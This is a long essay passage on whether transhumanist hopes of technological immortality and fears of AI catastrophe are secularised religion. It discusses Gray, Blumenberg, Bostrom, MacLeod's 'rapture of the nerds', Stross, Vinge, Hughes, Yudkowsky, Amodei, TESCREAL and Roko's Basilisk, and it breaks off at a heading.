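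Löwith's account fits part of what Kurzweil writes very well. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, much as Joachim divided history into three ages, and in the sixth epoch the universe wakes up. But the graphs in the same book fit Blumenberg's account, because they extend a process engineers are already carrying on. Kurzweil says he first drew them to time his inventions. I. J. Good's argument that machines will design better machines also needs no intervention from outside history.

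Kurzweil then says that the purpose of the universe is to move towards greater intelligence and knowledge. The question of what the universe is for can't come from a graph of computer prices or be answered by one. His claim is almost a textbook case of reoccupation. Using Blumenberg's distinction, a reader can agree with Gray that Kurzweil's answer is bad and still take the graphs seriously.

Vinge's singularity leaves Blumenberg's question open. It is a sudden break, like an apocalypse, but people and machines bring it about, and Vinge does not claim to know what follows.

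Blumenberg distinguishes too sharply between an end that God imposes and a process that humans carry on. The Hartlib circle in seventeenth-century England thought their own research was helping to bring about the millennium. They saw the human process and the divine event as parts of one plan, so some belief in progress did develop within Christian eschatology. Gray's difficulty is showing that Kurzweil got his belief from people like them and not from watching computers improve.

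### The transhumanists' family tree

Transhumanists usually answer that Gray is wrong about where their ideas come from. Max More, a British-born philosopher who helped found the modern movement, traces it to Enlightenment humanism. He wants perpetual improvement and rejects a perfect final state. If he means this, his transhumanism lacks the ending that led Löwith to compare Marx with the Bible.

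The philosopher Nick Bostrom traces a longer history in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). He starts with Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian hero who searches for a way to escape death, but he places the movement's roots in rational humanism. His Enlightenment examples support this view well. Julien Offray de La Mettrie argued in *Man a Machine* (1748) that humans have no immaterial soul. The Marquis de Condorcet, who was anticlerical, thought that medicine might lengthen human life with no specifiable limit. Benjamin Franklin wished he could be preserved in a cask of Madeira and revived in a century to see how America had turned out.

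Two other thinkers in Bostrom's lineage for transhumanism are less helpful to him because they bring Christianity into it. Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486) argues that humans can make themselves into whatever they choose, but in the *Oration* God tells Adam this. Francis Bacon expected the arts and sciences to repair part of the damage done by the Fall.

Gray would not see La Mettrie or Condorcet as counterexamples, because he thinks the Enlightenment was itself a secular form of Christianity. In the first chapter of *The Soul of the Marionette*, published as an extract in Macmillan's *The Faith of Puppets*, he writes that "forgotten or repressed religion" shapes secular thinking. This claim is as hard to test as Noble's claim that myths drove geneticists "consciously or not".

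Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, accepts both lineages and calls transhumanism a hybrid of secular and religious elements. Julian Huxley's example supports her view, and Gray's critics can't easily dismiss it. Huxley, the biologist who gave the movement its name in 1957, had written thirty years earlier in *Religion without Revelation* that he wanted a faith compatible with science, so at least one founder openly thought of himself as working on a religion.

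She concludes that transhumanism functions as a religion because it gives its followers a purpose, authoritative texts, leaders and a vision of the future. Marxist parties have offered their members all of these, so the test is loose. More usefully, she separates two groups. People who want drugs and implants to improve their lives now are continuing a secular tradition, while people who expect immortality in cyberspace have an eschatology. Gray aims his arguments about stored minds at the second group, and they give the first no reason to refuse a drug that slows ageing.

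### Do Gnostics want better bodies?

The ancient Gnostics were religious teachers and sects of the first Christian centuries. Many of them believed that an ignorant or malevolent lesser god had made the material world. In their version of the Eden story, God was a tyrant, the serpent was a liberator, and Adam and Eve were right to eat the fruit. Gray reduces Gnosticism to two articles of faith: humans are sparks of consciousness confined in matter, and a special kind of knowledge can set them free.

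This puts Gray at odds with Noble, though critics of transhumanism often cite the two together. The engineers Noble describes want to recover what Adam had before he disobeyed, while the Gnostics Gray describes think Adam was right to eat from the tree of knowledge and should have eaten more of its fruit.

Bernal is Gray's clearest modern case. His people who turn into light sound Gnostic, though light is as physical as a brain in a cylinder. The commenter on Callahan's blog objected that Bernal was a materialist, whereas the Gnostics despised matter. Callahan replied that the Gnostic tendency is about perfection through knowledge and has little to do with matter and spirit. This reply keeps the label but drops the first of Gray's two articles, and the remaining idea, perfection through knowledge, is broad enough to describe most medical students. Gray sometimes uses the word almost as broadly.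 Law & Liberty quotes him as saying that Gnosticism "has conquered the world", in which case calling transhumanists Gnostics does not distinguish them from other people.

The word "Gnostic", in its older sense, fits transhumanists badly. Gnostics saw the material world as a prison and wanted to escape it. In "A Letter to Mother Nature", Max More complains about the workmanship of the human body, as a Gnostic might, but he wants to improve the body by giving it lasting vitality, sharper senses and no fixed lifespan. Kurzweil hopes that intelligence will spread through the universe and transform all the "dumb matter" it meets, which would extend its presence in the material world.

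Gnostic knowledge also differs from the technical knowledge transhumanists rely on. For the Gnostics, learning that one's true home lay outside this world was already a large part of being saved. Understanding how a nanobot works would not make anyone immortal; someone would have to build it, and it would then work just as well in a patient who knew nothing about it.

*The Disappearing Human* applies the Gnostic label more carefully than Gray does. It finds the same longing to escape the body in transhumanism as in ancient Gnosticism, but denies that transhumanism reproduces Gnosticism, because transhumanists do not believe in a divine spirit trapped inside each person. The comparison fits Moravec and William Sims Bainbridge, the National Science Foundation official, whom the article quotes as speculating that people may come to see biological life as an "extended" childhood before their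 real life in cyberspace. It fits Kurzweil only in part, since he wants a body that he can change, and it doesn't fit someone who wants a healthy body in old age.

Gray gives another reason for the label in his 2017 article, where he argues that the hope of detaching the mind from the flesh is "at odds with scientific materialism". He contrasts this hope with the view of the Roman poet Lucretius that the mind is material and dies with the body. But a materialist can believe that a mind needs something physical to run on without believing that it has to be a brain. Gray also warns that uploaded minds would still depend on computers and would vanish if the computers failed. Anyone who expects to live on a computer already knows this, so their hope differs from the Gnostic hope of escaping matter altogether.

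## Where did "the rapture of the nerds" come from, and what does the joke argue?

Gray argues over several books that hopes of technological immortality are religion in disguise. A character in Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* makes the comparison in four words, "the Rapture for nerds". Critics have repeated the line ever since, usually to dismiss the singularity. In the novel, however, the nerds do get their Rapture, and the woman who laughs at them has her own motives.

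### A communist's insult

The speaker is Ellen May Ngwethu, who lives in an anarcho-communist utopia of thirty billion people. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999) describes her society as running on "crass self-interest" and a philosophy in which might makes right. She is mocking the Outwarders, people who gave up their bodies to live as software.

Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, reminded other science-fiction fans that these nerds turned out to be right. The Outwarders transformed themselves and built a wormhole, but then went mad and fell into Jupiter. Their descendants are sane again and conscious, not programs that merely imitate people. Ellen destroys them by bombarding them with comets. A fan who answered Sullivan called them explicitly hostile to humans, which gives her some justification. Shalizi still had no idea whether she had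 saved the human race, committed the biggest mass murder in history, or both.

MacLeod has the prediction come true, but the first people to enter the new life lose their minds instead of getting what was promised. He gives the joke to Ellen, who benefits from it because it is easier to bomb people she is used to laughing at. Gray regards communism as a Christian hope with God removed, so in his terms Ellen's own communist society is also a secular paradise, like the one she mocks.

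MacLeod later turned the joke into a proper name in *Newton's Wake* (2004). As coalescent explains in *Macleod's Wake*, American military AIs transcend in the opening minutes of a war with Europe, an event the survivors call the Hard Rapture. The godlike machines soon disappear, and the humans left in the ruins split over whether to go back for the people who were uploaded.

MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion with readers about a novel the two science-fiction writers had written together, Stross reported that MacLeod says he got it elsewhere. Stross couldn't remember where, but promised to ask him again. Nobody in the discussion produced an earlier source.

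Believers were making much the same joke about themselves at about the same time. Williams's *On our way to the technorapture* (1999) reports that the Extropians, the transhumanists around Max More, jokingly used the word "technorapture" for the strange future they expected by the 2030s. The article appeared a year after MacLeod's novel, so it doesn't show who made the joke first. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* made the comparison respectfully, praising Vinge for adding to a long tradition of thought about how humans might reach a higher state. People had once looked to prayer, good conduct or mental discipline for this, and the contributor called the newer, technological route "techno-transcendentalism".

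### When progress runs out

Cory Doctorow expanded the joke into an argument in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* (2007), a column for the science-fiction magazine *Locus*. He contrasts two ways of imagining history. People who believe in a fall from grace think each generation is worse than the one before. For example, Doctorow has an Orthodox Jewish friend whose tradition forbids rabbis to overrule earlier rabbis, because the earlier ones were closer to the perfection of the Garden of Eden. If things keep getting worse, they eventually reach a bottom, which is the apocalypse. People who believe in progress think each generation builds on the last. This progress must also end, if only because people run out of improvements to imagine, and Doctorow says science fiction calls this upper limit the singularity.

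Noble thought that engineers wanted to recover what Adam had lost. Doctorow similarly presents progress as the opposite of the Fall. He describes it as "falling in reverse", which, if it went on long enough, would presumably lead back to Eden.

In his column, Doctorow draws on the psychology in Daniel Gilbert's *Stumbling on Happiness* (2006). People fill the gaps in their memories and expectations with whatever they feel now. They will remember breakfast as delicious if they are enjoying a good lunch, and as awful if they are eating airline food. Doctorow concludes that both progress and the fall from grace are illusions.

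That conclusion doesn't follow. People may be bad at predicting what will make them happy, but that doesn't affect whether computers get faster or fewer children die. Gilbert's finding also fits the singularity badly. If people imagine the future as too much like the present, they should expect too little change, but Vinge expected more change than anyone could describe.

Doctorow's column also misdescribes Vinge's singularity as the point when people can upload their minds, run them faster and make copies. Vinge's 1993 paper listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and none of them required uploading. A reader named David Harmon objected below the column that the original idea was much simpler: some advances would have effects so sweeping that no one could predict what society would be like afterwards.

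Still, the complaint that a forecast is suspiciously pleasant deserves consideration. It is a claim about the motives of the people who make or believe the forecast, so the evidence has to come from them. A novelist can invent a fool who believes in the singularity because he fears death, but this does not show how many real believers resemble him.

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) can support a different point, that the singularity and paradise are separate ideas. It follows three generations of a family through a singularity. Manfred, an inventor, can hardly remember who he is without his smart glasses. His daughter Amber uploads her mind and travels to another star in the memory of a tiny ship, and her son Sirhan lives in a solar system that machines have largely converted into computing hardware. The selfish minds that take over dismantle planets for raw material and have no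 use for people, uploaded or not.

Stross told the news agency AFP that when he wrote the story he had been an overworked programmer at an internet start-up, close to a nervous breakdown, and was trying to "bottle up" his future shock. His selfish machines are invented, so they can't show that real ones will be selfish. But the story makes sense, which is enough to refute the view that superhuman intelligence would be good for humans by definition.

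### Vinge's empty Earth

The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who had published a book about the singularity in 1997, replied in the comments under Doctorow's column. He found MacLeod's joke amusing "the first couple of times" but thought Vinge had answered it more than twenty years earlier, in the afterword to *Marooned in Realtime* (1986).

Vinge had good reason to think about the Rapture when he wrote that novel. His characters spend millions of years in suspended animation and emerge on an Earth from which nearly everyone else has vanished. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that Vinge only implies that a singularity took them. Williams describes Christian adventure paperbacks in which teenagers cross an America emptied by the Rapture. A reader in 1986 could reasonably have found Vinge's novel similar, although Sullivan insists that Vinge meant the disappearance as a plot device,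 not a forecast.

In the afterword, Vinge called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement should coincide, as the year 2000 approached, with objective evidence of a coming singularity. He thought people might confuse the two kinds of expectation.

A rough test supports Vinge's explanation about the calendar. If the approaching millennium had drawn people to the singularity, they should have lost interest once 2000 had passed without incident. But the idea became much better known after Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. People could still have had a religious motive that did not depend on the date, such as wanting to live forever.

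Broderick also quoted his own book, in which he denied that the singularity was the Parousia (the Second Coming): "Nobody expects Jesus Christ to be there." This is true, but it does not answer the joke, which is that the nerds have kept the Rapture and left out Jesus. He continues, "you, on the other hand, might be", and adds that some of the dead might be revived if their heads were frozen.

His better defence is that the singularity is a scientific metaphor, taken from the steep rise of an exponential graph, and that everything else is guesswork mixed with hope and dread. This protects a bare claim about accelerating technology, but he concedes that the uploading and immortality that attract most readers to the subject, and that Geraci compares with the apocalypses, are part of the guesswork. Broderick (2012) later asked whether the coming change might be "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia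 but some secular mix of both", which is close to what MacLeod's heroine had said.

Other supporters deny the resemblance altogether. *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* (Singularity Utopia, 2011) calls the singularity "the opposite of religion" because it rests on confidence in human powers, not supernatural ones. Gray would not accept this defence, because he objects precisely to the confidence that human powers will save humanity. The description is also odd because, after the singularity, humans would no longer be the most capable beings on Earth.

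### Who gets taken?

Darby's Rapture is only for the faithful, and some critics use the joke to say that the singularity will be just as exclusive. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Is the singularity the elite geeks version of the rapture* says that "only a few will get there" and quotes a newspaper report that Google had given Singularity University more than $250,000, and that some of Google's earliest employees had given $100,000 each and belonged to the university's "founding circle".

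These figures show that rich people liked the university, which sold courses rather than immortality. The comparison is also loose, because Darby's Christ selects people for their faith, regardless of wealth. The worry about technology is mainly about price, and it would be just as serious without the doctrine of the Rapture. Its seriousness depends on how quickly the price would fall.

Two of Doctorow's readers argued about this below his column. Steven Francis Murphy thought many people would be unable to afford uploading or would not want it, so the world would divide into haves and have-nots as usual. An anonymous reader answered that nobody would be left behind. If he still existed as a distinct being, he said, he would scoop up all the have-nots, place them in a billion simulated lives and find out which life each preferred. He meant this kindly, but he overlooked Murphy's point that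 some people would not want to be uploaded.

Doctorow and Stross's comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) takes place at the end of the twenty-first century. About a billion people still live on Earth, and the rest have joined a vast society of minds running on computers made from dismantled planets. Huw Jones, a Welsh technophobe who makes pottery and owns nothing more advanced than a bicycle, has stayed behind, though his parents have uploaded themselves. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, he is called to Libya to serve on a jury that judges new technology. There he catches a virus that turns him into a sensing device for an alien ambassador, partly because speaking Welsh has exercised his vocal tract so well. He is taken to America and then into the computers, where he has to testify before a galactic court that is considering whether to eliminate everyone who still has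 a body. Michigan Public (2012) says he only wants to go home.

The authors make fun of nearly everyone. The United States has become the backward Sovereign Christian States of America, so in this Rapture the Christians are the ones left behind. A merger has created a company called Facebook-Goldman-AOL. Second Life, where Geraci found many people sympathetic to uploading, is now "a sandbox for recently uploaded primitives". Uploaded people adjust their moods and mental abilities with sliders, as players adjust a character in a computer game.

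Doctorow described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence", though the title suggests contempt. He said parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they did its promoters. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and said he would find it "kind of cool" if everyone uploaded to "AI heaven" tomorrow.

The Los Angeles Review of Books enjoyed the jokes but thought the novel offered little else, and that its constant absurdity made even its serious ideas hard to accept. Huw's predicament does contain one serious idea, that a person might reasonably refuse paradise and then find that the people who accepted it can decide whether he lives. Fiction is good at showing this because the idea depends on how refusing would feel. But Huw's story isn't evidence of how many people would refuse, or of whether anyone would force them.

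### Magic pixie dust

Stross once aimed the joke at his fellow novelists. In an interview that Canavan (2008) quotes, he complained that many writers had misunderstood Vinge and used the singularity as "magic pixie dust that could do anything". A character can come back from the dead, for example, because there has been a singularity. This explains nothing, since the same answer would work equally well for any other event in the plot.

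Novels are better evidence for this complaint than for the others, because it is about novels. A Los Angeles Review of Books review of *The Rapture of the Nerds* and an anthology of singularity stories similarly argues that if nobody can foresee what lies beyond the singularity, one vision of it is as good as another, so a form of fiction whose writers pride themselves on scientific rigour ends up with no rules.

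Sullivan and another fan, Wayne Throop, disagreed about how far this goes. Throop thought much singularity technology was just telepathy and telekinesis performed with equipment. Sullivan answered that he could see how the equipment was supposed to work, so whether it was possible was largely a matter of engineering, whereas psychic powers do not exist. His distinction gives readers a way to judge particular stories. If a writer explains how a machine scans a brain, a neuroscientist can dispute the explanation, which isn't possible when the writer says only that the singularity did it.

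Vinge never claimed to know what would follow superhuman intelligence. In September 1998 he reduced his position to two statements: superhuman intelligence was plausible within some years if technical progress continued, and the progress it produced would be harder to understand than past advances. He added that this left the form of the post-human world entirely open, so his position gives no basis for promising anyone heaven. It is wishful thinking to say that nobody can know what the singularity will bring and then list immortality among its benefits.

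Sullivan traces Vinge's wall across the future to a rejection letter. Vinge had published a story about a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence and proposed a sequel about an enhanced human. The editor John W. Campbell rejected it, writing, "You can't tell this story, and neither can anyone else." A writer can't convincingly invent the thoughts of someone much cleverer than himself. If Sullivan is right, the part of the singularity that most resembles a religious mystery began as a problem in writing fiction. He also thinks people confuse predicting a superhuman society with understanding one. Humans might be unable to predict such a society but still understand it once they saw it.

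### Former Christians

In June 2011 Stross published the essay "Three Arguments Against the Singularity" to correct readers of *Accelerando* who kept mistaking him for a believer. He argued that people want machines that do particular jobs, not machines with wills of their own, which would raise ethical problems and attract regulation. He also argued that an uploaded mind would need a simulated body. He set aside the idea that people already live in a simulation, because nobody could test it.

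None of this depends on the singularity being a religion. Stross's essay discusses religion mainly as an obstacle. He expected people who believe in an afterlife to fight uploading because it implies that there is no immortal soul.

A week later he took a different line in "Federov's Rapture", presenting Gray's Russian example, Nikolai Fedorov, as a root of Extropian thought. In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader calls the essay guilt by association and complains that Stross never completes an argument. Another asks whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one. A third argues that the same reasoning would make admirers of the Enlightenment antisemites, since the Enlightenment owed something to the Reformation, and Martin Luther hated Jews. Even a reader with little sympathy for transhumanism finds only the history interesting, not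 the argument.

One of them proposed a fair rule, that Fedorov's beliefs matter to an assessment of transhumanism only if transhumanists still hold some belief of his that is wrong on other grounds. Transhumanists do not seem to have kept much of his ethics. In a passage reproduced in Futurismic's *Singularity linkage*, the essay describes him as appalled by the lack of love between people, whereas the Extropians Stross remembers had "a strong libertarian bent".

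Twenty years after *Accelerando*, Stross told AFP that a similar criticism applies to a broader set of beliefs called "TESCREAL", an acronym that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the historian Émile Torres use for a group including transhumanism, singularitarianism and cosmism. He said TESCREAL is what happens when bright, technically minded "former Christians" reinvent religion. He added that Christianity is a template for religions that collect ideas from everywhere and stick them together, and that TESCREAL does the same with ideas about technology.

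Stross makes a claim about real people's upbringing, which a survey could test. The survey would need a comparison group, because America has many former Christians and most of them don't seek to upload their minds. Kurzweil fits the description only loosely, since he belonged to a Unitarian youth organization. Gebru and Torres trace the same set of beliefs to twentieth-century eugenics. Beliefs can have more than one source, but critics who disagree about which source matters can't all be describing the main reason people hold them.

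To show where these ideas came from, we would need letters, reading lists and old mailing-list messages rather than a novel. Stross has a little of this evidence. He read the Extropians' list and used it for *Accelerando*. He believes that Kurzweil "strip-mined" the same conversations for his books, which contradicts Kurzweil's account of starting from his own graphs. But even if Stross is right, this traces the ideas back only to a group of programmers in the 1990s, not to the Bible.

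A 2010 MetaFilter thread, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, quotes a jibe about Vinge by the comics writer Warren Ellis. Ellis could think of only one other science-fiction writer, Scientology's founder L. Ron Hubbard, who had invented a religion that was also a science-fiction fantasy. The jibe traces a religion to science fiction, rather than tracing a technological idea to religion. It is unfair to Vinge, who took the central mechanism from I. J. Good and didn't start a church. But Ellis was right to look for the source in science fiction, where many people first met the idea.

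Geraci has observed that the satirists helped to make these ideas familiar. Readers have to learn what uploading is to get the jokes about Huw Jones, and those who took Stross for a believer had learned about the singularity from him. In a 2023 remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Stross complained that rich technologists had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". He told AFP that he was working on a far-future story in which people fight holy wars over who will make the rules in an upload heaven that nobody has built.

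## Are fears of AI catastrophe religious in the same way as hopes of AI paradise?

Ken MacLeod's joke mocked people who expected machines to save them by likening them to religious believers, and critics now make the same comparison with people who expect machines to kill them. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that worry about AI risk had become a millenarian apocalypse cult, and added that California is famous for its cults.

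A forecast that AI will kill everyone could resemble the plagues and lake of fire in Revelation without resembling its new heaven and earth. The comparison to religion is still surprising, because apocalyptic religions usually offer their members a better fate.

### Four errors

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), James Hughes, a sociologist who was a director of the World Transhumanist Association, suggested a way to sort such beliefs. He started from an old disagreement among Christians about who brings about the millennium. Premillennialists expect everything to get much worse until Christ returns. They think people can't change the timetable, so the best a believer can do is save souls. Postmillennialists think people must build the kingdom of God first, a belief that inspired campaigns against slavery and alcohol. Amillennialists, including Augustine,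 think the millennium has already begun.

Hughes found the same three positions among Marxists. Some expected capitalism to destroy itself, others thought a revolutionary party had to help, and some communists abroad believed that Stalin or Mao had already built paradise.

Hughes then named four errors to watch for in any talk about the future. Utopian optimism and apocalyptic pessimism are errors of outlook. Fatalism and messianism are errors about what people can do. A fatalist thinks no human action will change the result, and a messianist thinks one person, group or project has a unique part in securing it. Hughes mentions only in passing whether the change comes gradually or suddenly. The speed of change matters a good deal for AI, because people can correct mistakes during a slow change and may not get the chance during a fast one.

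Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, show how close hopes and fears about technology may be. They agreed about which technologies were coming and roughly when, but Kurzweil expected to live forever, while Joy feared that self-replicating machines and organisms could end human life. In a 2000 article for *Wired*, Joy asked researchers everywhere to voluntarily stop working on them. In 2005 the two men jointly condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, which they thought terrorists could use to make the virus.

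More recent positions also fit on Hughes's scales, with speed added as another scale. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments should ban superhuman AI by treaty. Amodei expects enormous benefits from AI but warns of disasters on the way.

| | Speed | Outlook | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Smooth acceleration up to a rupture in 2045 | Hopeful | Stay alive until it comes |
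| Andreessen | Gradual | Hopeful | Build quickly and keep regulators away |
| Yudkowsky in the 2000s | Sudden | Hopeful or fearful, depending on the design | Let a small group build a friendly machine first |
| Yudkowsky in 2025 | Sudden | Fearful | Ban it by treaty |
| Amodei | Fast, over several years | Both | Control it and slow it down |

Yudkowsky appears twice because he changed his mind about what to do. Hughes considered Yudkowsky's early project messianic because it left the fate of humanity to a few programmers. By 2025, Yudkowsky was appealing to governments and the public.

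Hughes thought that underrating politics was a main symptom of all four errors, and people who campaign for a treaty don't show it. But he also warned that people who find politics too slow may turn to violence or strong leaders. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments enforcing an international agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Some critics took this as a sign of fanaticism, but states already threaten force over nuclear weapons. The remark shows how dangerous he thinks the machines would be, but not that he has given up on politics.

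Hughes also did not believe that a fear must be mistaken if it sounds millennial. He thought people were right to be terrified during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He suspected that dread of bioterrorism had drawn American money away from ordinary epidemics, which were more likely to kill people. About twelve years before Covid-19 appeared, he wondered whether governments had felt too little apocalyptic anxiety about new plagues.

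### Hope at a conference, despair on a forum

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, thinks hope and despair about AI have a common root. Singler and Watts (2024) suggest in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* that AI can be seen as a millenarian project because its ultimate goal, a machine as intelligent as a human, always seems to lie in the future. But nuclear fusion would also fit that description, and few people call it millenarian.

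Singler's fieldwork is more informative. She observed hope at a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain, where about sixty people, mostly young white men, discussed how to end suffering by redesigning human beings. Some talked of the Earth as disposable. One speaker told the audience to do more than write journal articles. When Singler said that their search for the ultimate basis of goodness sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

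She found despair on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. In a 2016 survey of its users, 84 per cent of those who answered held no religious views, but only 30 per cent came from families without any. These figures are consistent with Stross's remark about former believers, though a survey of programmers in general might give similar results.

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it, and that it could even simulate the dead to torment them. Some users said they had heard the same idea in Sunday school. It became known as Roko's Basilisk, after a mythical creature that harms anyone who sees it, because by Roko's reasoning only people who had heard of the machine were in danger. Yudkowsky banned the subject and said the post had caused "actual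 psychological damage" to some readers.

Singler concludes that anxiety about the present underlies both the hope and the despair, and that both lead to calls for action. She is probably right, but anxiety also leads people to act in secular matters, such as going to the dentist, so this pattern does not show that either the hope or the despair is religious.

The Basilisk matches religious doctrine unusually closely, with an all-powerful judge, a resurrection and a hell, but it is not typical of fears about AI. One user proposed it, and the forum's founder suppressed it. People who fear that AI will kill everyone do not normally expect it to resurrect and punish them.

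### What the accusers want

More than half a century ago, Hans Blumenberg and the political theorist Judith Shklar objected that the idea of secular apocalyptic thought was vague and too often used as a rhetorical weapon. Jones (2022) thinks scholars have largely neglected this criticism, as he writes in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*. The criticism applies well to the quarrel over AI, in which people with opposite aims use the same comparison to religion.

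Andreessen wants governments to leave AI companies alone, and his firm invests in such companies. In his essay he asks what evidence would show that the warnings are false, a fair question that has nothing to do with cults. But the future he describes sounds at least as religious as the one he mocks. He says every child will have a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful". Kurzweil used a similar list to describe God. Later in 2023 Andreessen published a manifesto in which many sentences begin with "We believe".

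Gebru and Torres criticize both those who long for superhuman AI and those who fear it. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the magazine. The acronym groups transhumanism and related beliefs with rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which are its last letters. Rationalism here means the movement around LessWrong, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

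In their 2024 paper on this "bundle", Gebru and Torres argue that its values, which they trace to eugenics, drive much of the effort to build AGI. They say people in the movement talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability for the harm their systems do. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, mocks executives who promise imminent utopia for seven trillion dollars. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety rules for each, instead of a machine that is supposed to know everything.

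Like Noble, Gebru and Torres mainly make a claim about where ideas came from, but they trace them to eugenicists rather than monks. Their claim has to cover people who want opposite things, because the TESCREAL bundle includes Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build superhuman AI. But Gebru and Torres can point to evidence that his warnings helped start the race to build it. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting so many people interested in it.

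The political scientist Henry Farrell also saw these hopes and fears as two branches of one faith. In *The Economist* in December 2023, just after OpenAI had fired and rehired Altman, he compared the split among AI engineers to a religious schism between a sect that worshipped progress and another that was terrified of godlike machines. His precedent was the movement of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who proposed a religion of science under a Council of Newton. That movement also broke up into feuding sects. Farrell complained that the new feud had pushed practical questions about AI aside.

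Will Douglas Heaven made a similar complaint in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025, but he compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He argued that the belief survives when things don't go to plan, promises a better future to people who uncover hidden truths, and offers salvation from the horrors of this world. The first feature could apply to anyone who keeps postponing a predicted date, but the other two do not fit someone who thinks AGI will kill everybody.

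Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist, is mainly concerned with power. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he describes an ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to a technical one, promises escape from death and all other limits, and makes its promoters rich. He criticizes people who fear superintelligence as well as those who want it, because he thinks neither future is plausible and both distract from present problems. He wants to stop anyone from accumulating a billionaire's fortune.

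*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay addressed to effective altruists, makes a more modest proposal. It compares evangelicals, climate scientists and AI researchers, and suggests that religious narratives may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to exaggerate the danger of AI relative to climate change. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change. These estimates may well be wrong, but Ord had a secular reason for the gap, since even severe warming seems unlikely to kill everyone. A critic would have to answer that argument before using religion to explain his mistake.

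Amodei accuses some people who share his hopes or fears about AI of treating the subject religiously. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he complained about AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and called it "dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he criticized people who think about the risks in a quasi-religious way and demand extreme action without enough evidence. He wants a sober discussion that leads to carefully targeted rules. He runs a company that builds the technology, which gives him a commercial reason to prefer such rules to a ban. He took the title of the first essay from a poem by Richard Brautigan, in which machines free people from labour and return them to nature, much like Eden.

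### An ending without a moral

The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan thinks extinction is very different from apocalypse. His book *X-Risk* (2020) traces how people came to realize that their species could disappear. In his view, an apocalypse completes a moral story by revealing what the suffering was for and who was right. Extinction completes no such story, because it leaves nobody for whom the story could mean anything.

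Moynihan argues that people couldn't properly conceive of extinction while they assumed that the universe would always preserve or replace whatever was valuable. They began to give up this assumption during the Enlightenment. If he is right, the fear of extinction came from losing a comforting belief, so it does not descend from religion in the way that Noble and Gray describe.

Hughes's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic supports Moynihan. Hughes found very few faiths that foretold an end with nothing good after it. Even in the Norse story of Ragnarok, where gods and humans lose and the earth is destroyed, a new earth appears and the few survivors live there in peace. The idea of a final end became popular only in more secular times, and new versions multiplied after the invention of nuclear weapons.

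Warnings of extinction mostly lack the religious features that Geraci found in Kurzweil and Moravec, such as the new body and the resurrection. Most also lack the certainty of Revelation, in which God is sure to win. Most people who warn about AI give odds, and Ord puts the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe this century at one in ten. Yudkowsky and Soares are much closer to certainty, but the prediction in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, depends on someone building superhuman AI.

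Believers in AI catastrophe would get no reward either. Unlike Darby's Christ, a superintelligence that killed everyone would not spare the people who had warned about it. They may gain attention, jobs and donations in the meantime, but so may people who warn about other dangers, such as asteroids.

Moral judgement is harder to rule out, because some warners blame AI companies for recklessness, and a story in which proud inventors lose control of their creation can sound like a punishment. But in the usual forecast, the machine kills people because it has another use for their atoms, not to punish them. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," Yudkowsky wrote in another chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It kills babies as well as AI executives. The biblical Flood killed babies too, but God spared Noah because he was righteous.

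Moynihan's distinction doesn't fit everyone who expects humans to disappear. Someone who thinks of intelligent machines as humanity's children, as Moravec does, could see human extinction as completing a story in which the machines are the heirs.

The comparison with religion also fits only part of what people mean by "existential risk". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, quotes Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which includes any event that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. The chapter argues that this threshold is far too high, because a disaster could cause suffering all over the world and still not qualify.

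Applying Bostrom's definition of existential risk requires some idea of what humanity might otherwise become. If someone imagines deathless minds spread across the galaxy, part of what she fears is losing that paradise, so any religious element in her hope is also in her fear. But a father can fear that a machine will kill his children without having any theory about humanity's potential.

### Calls to slow down

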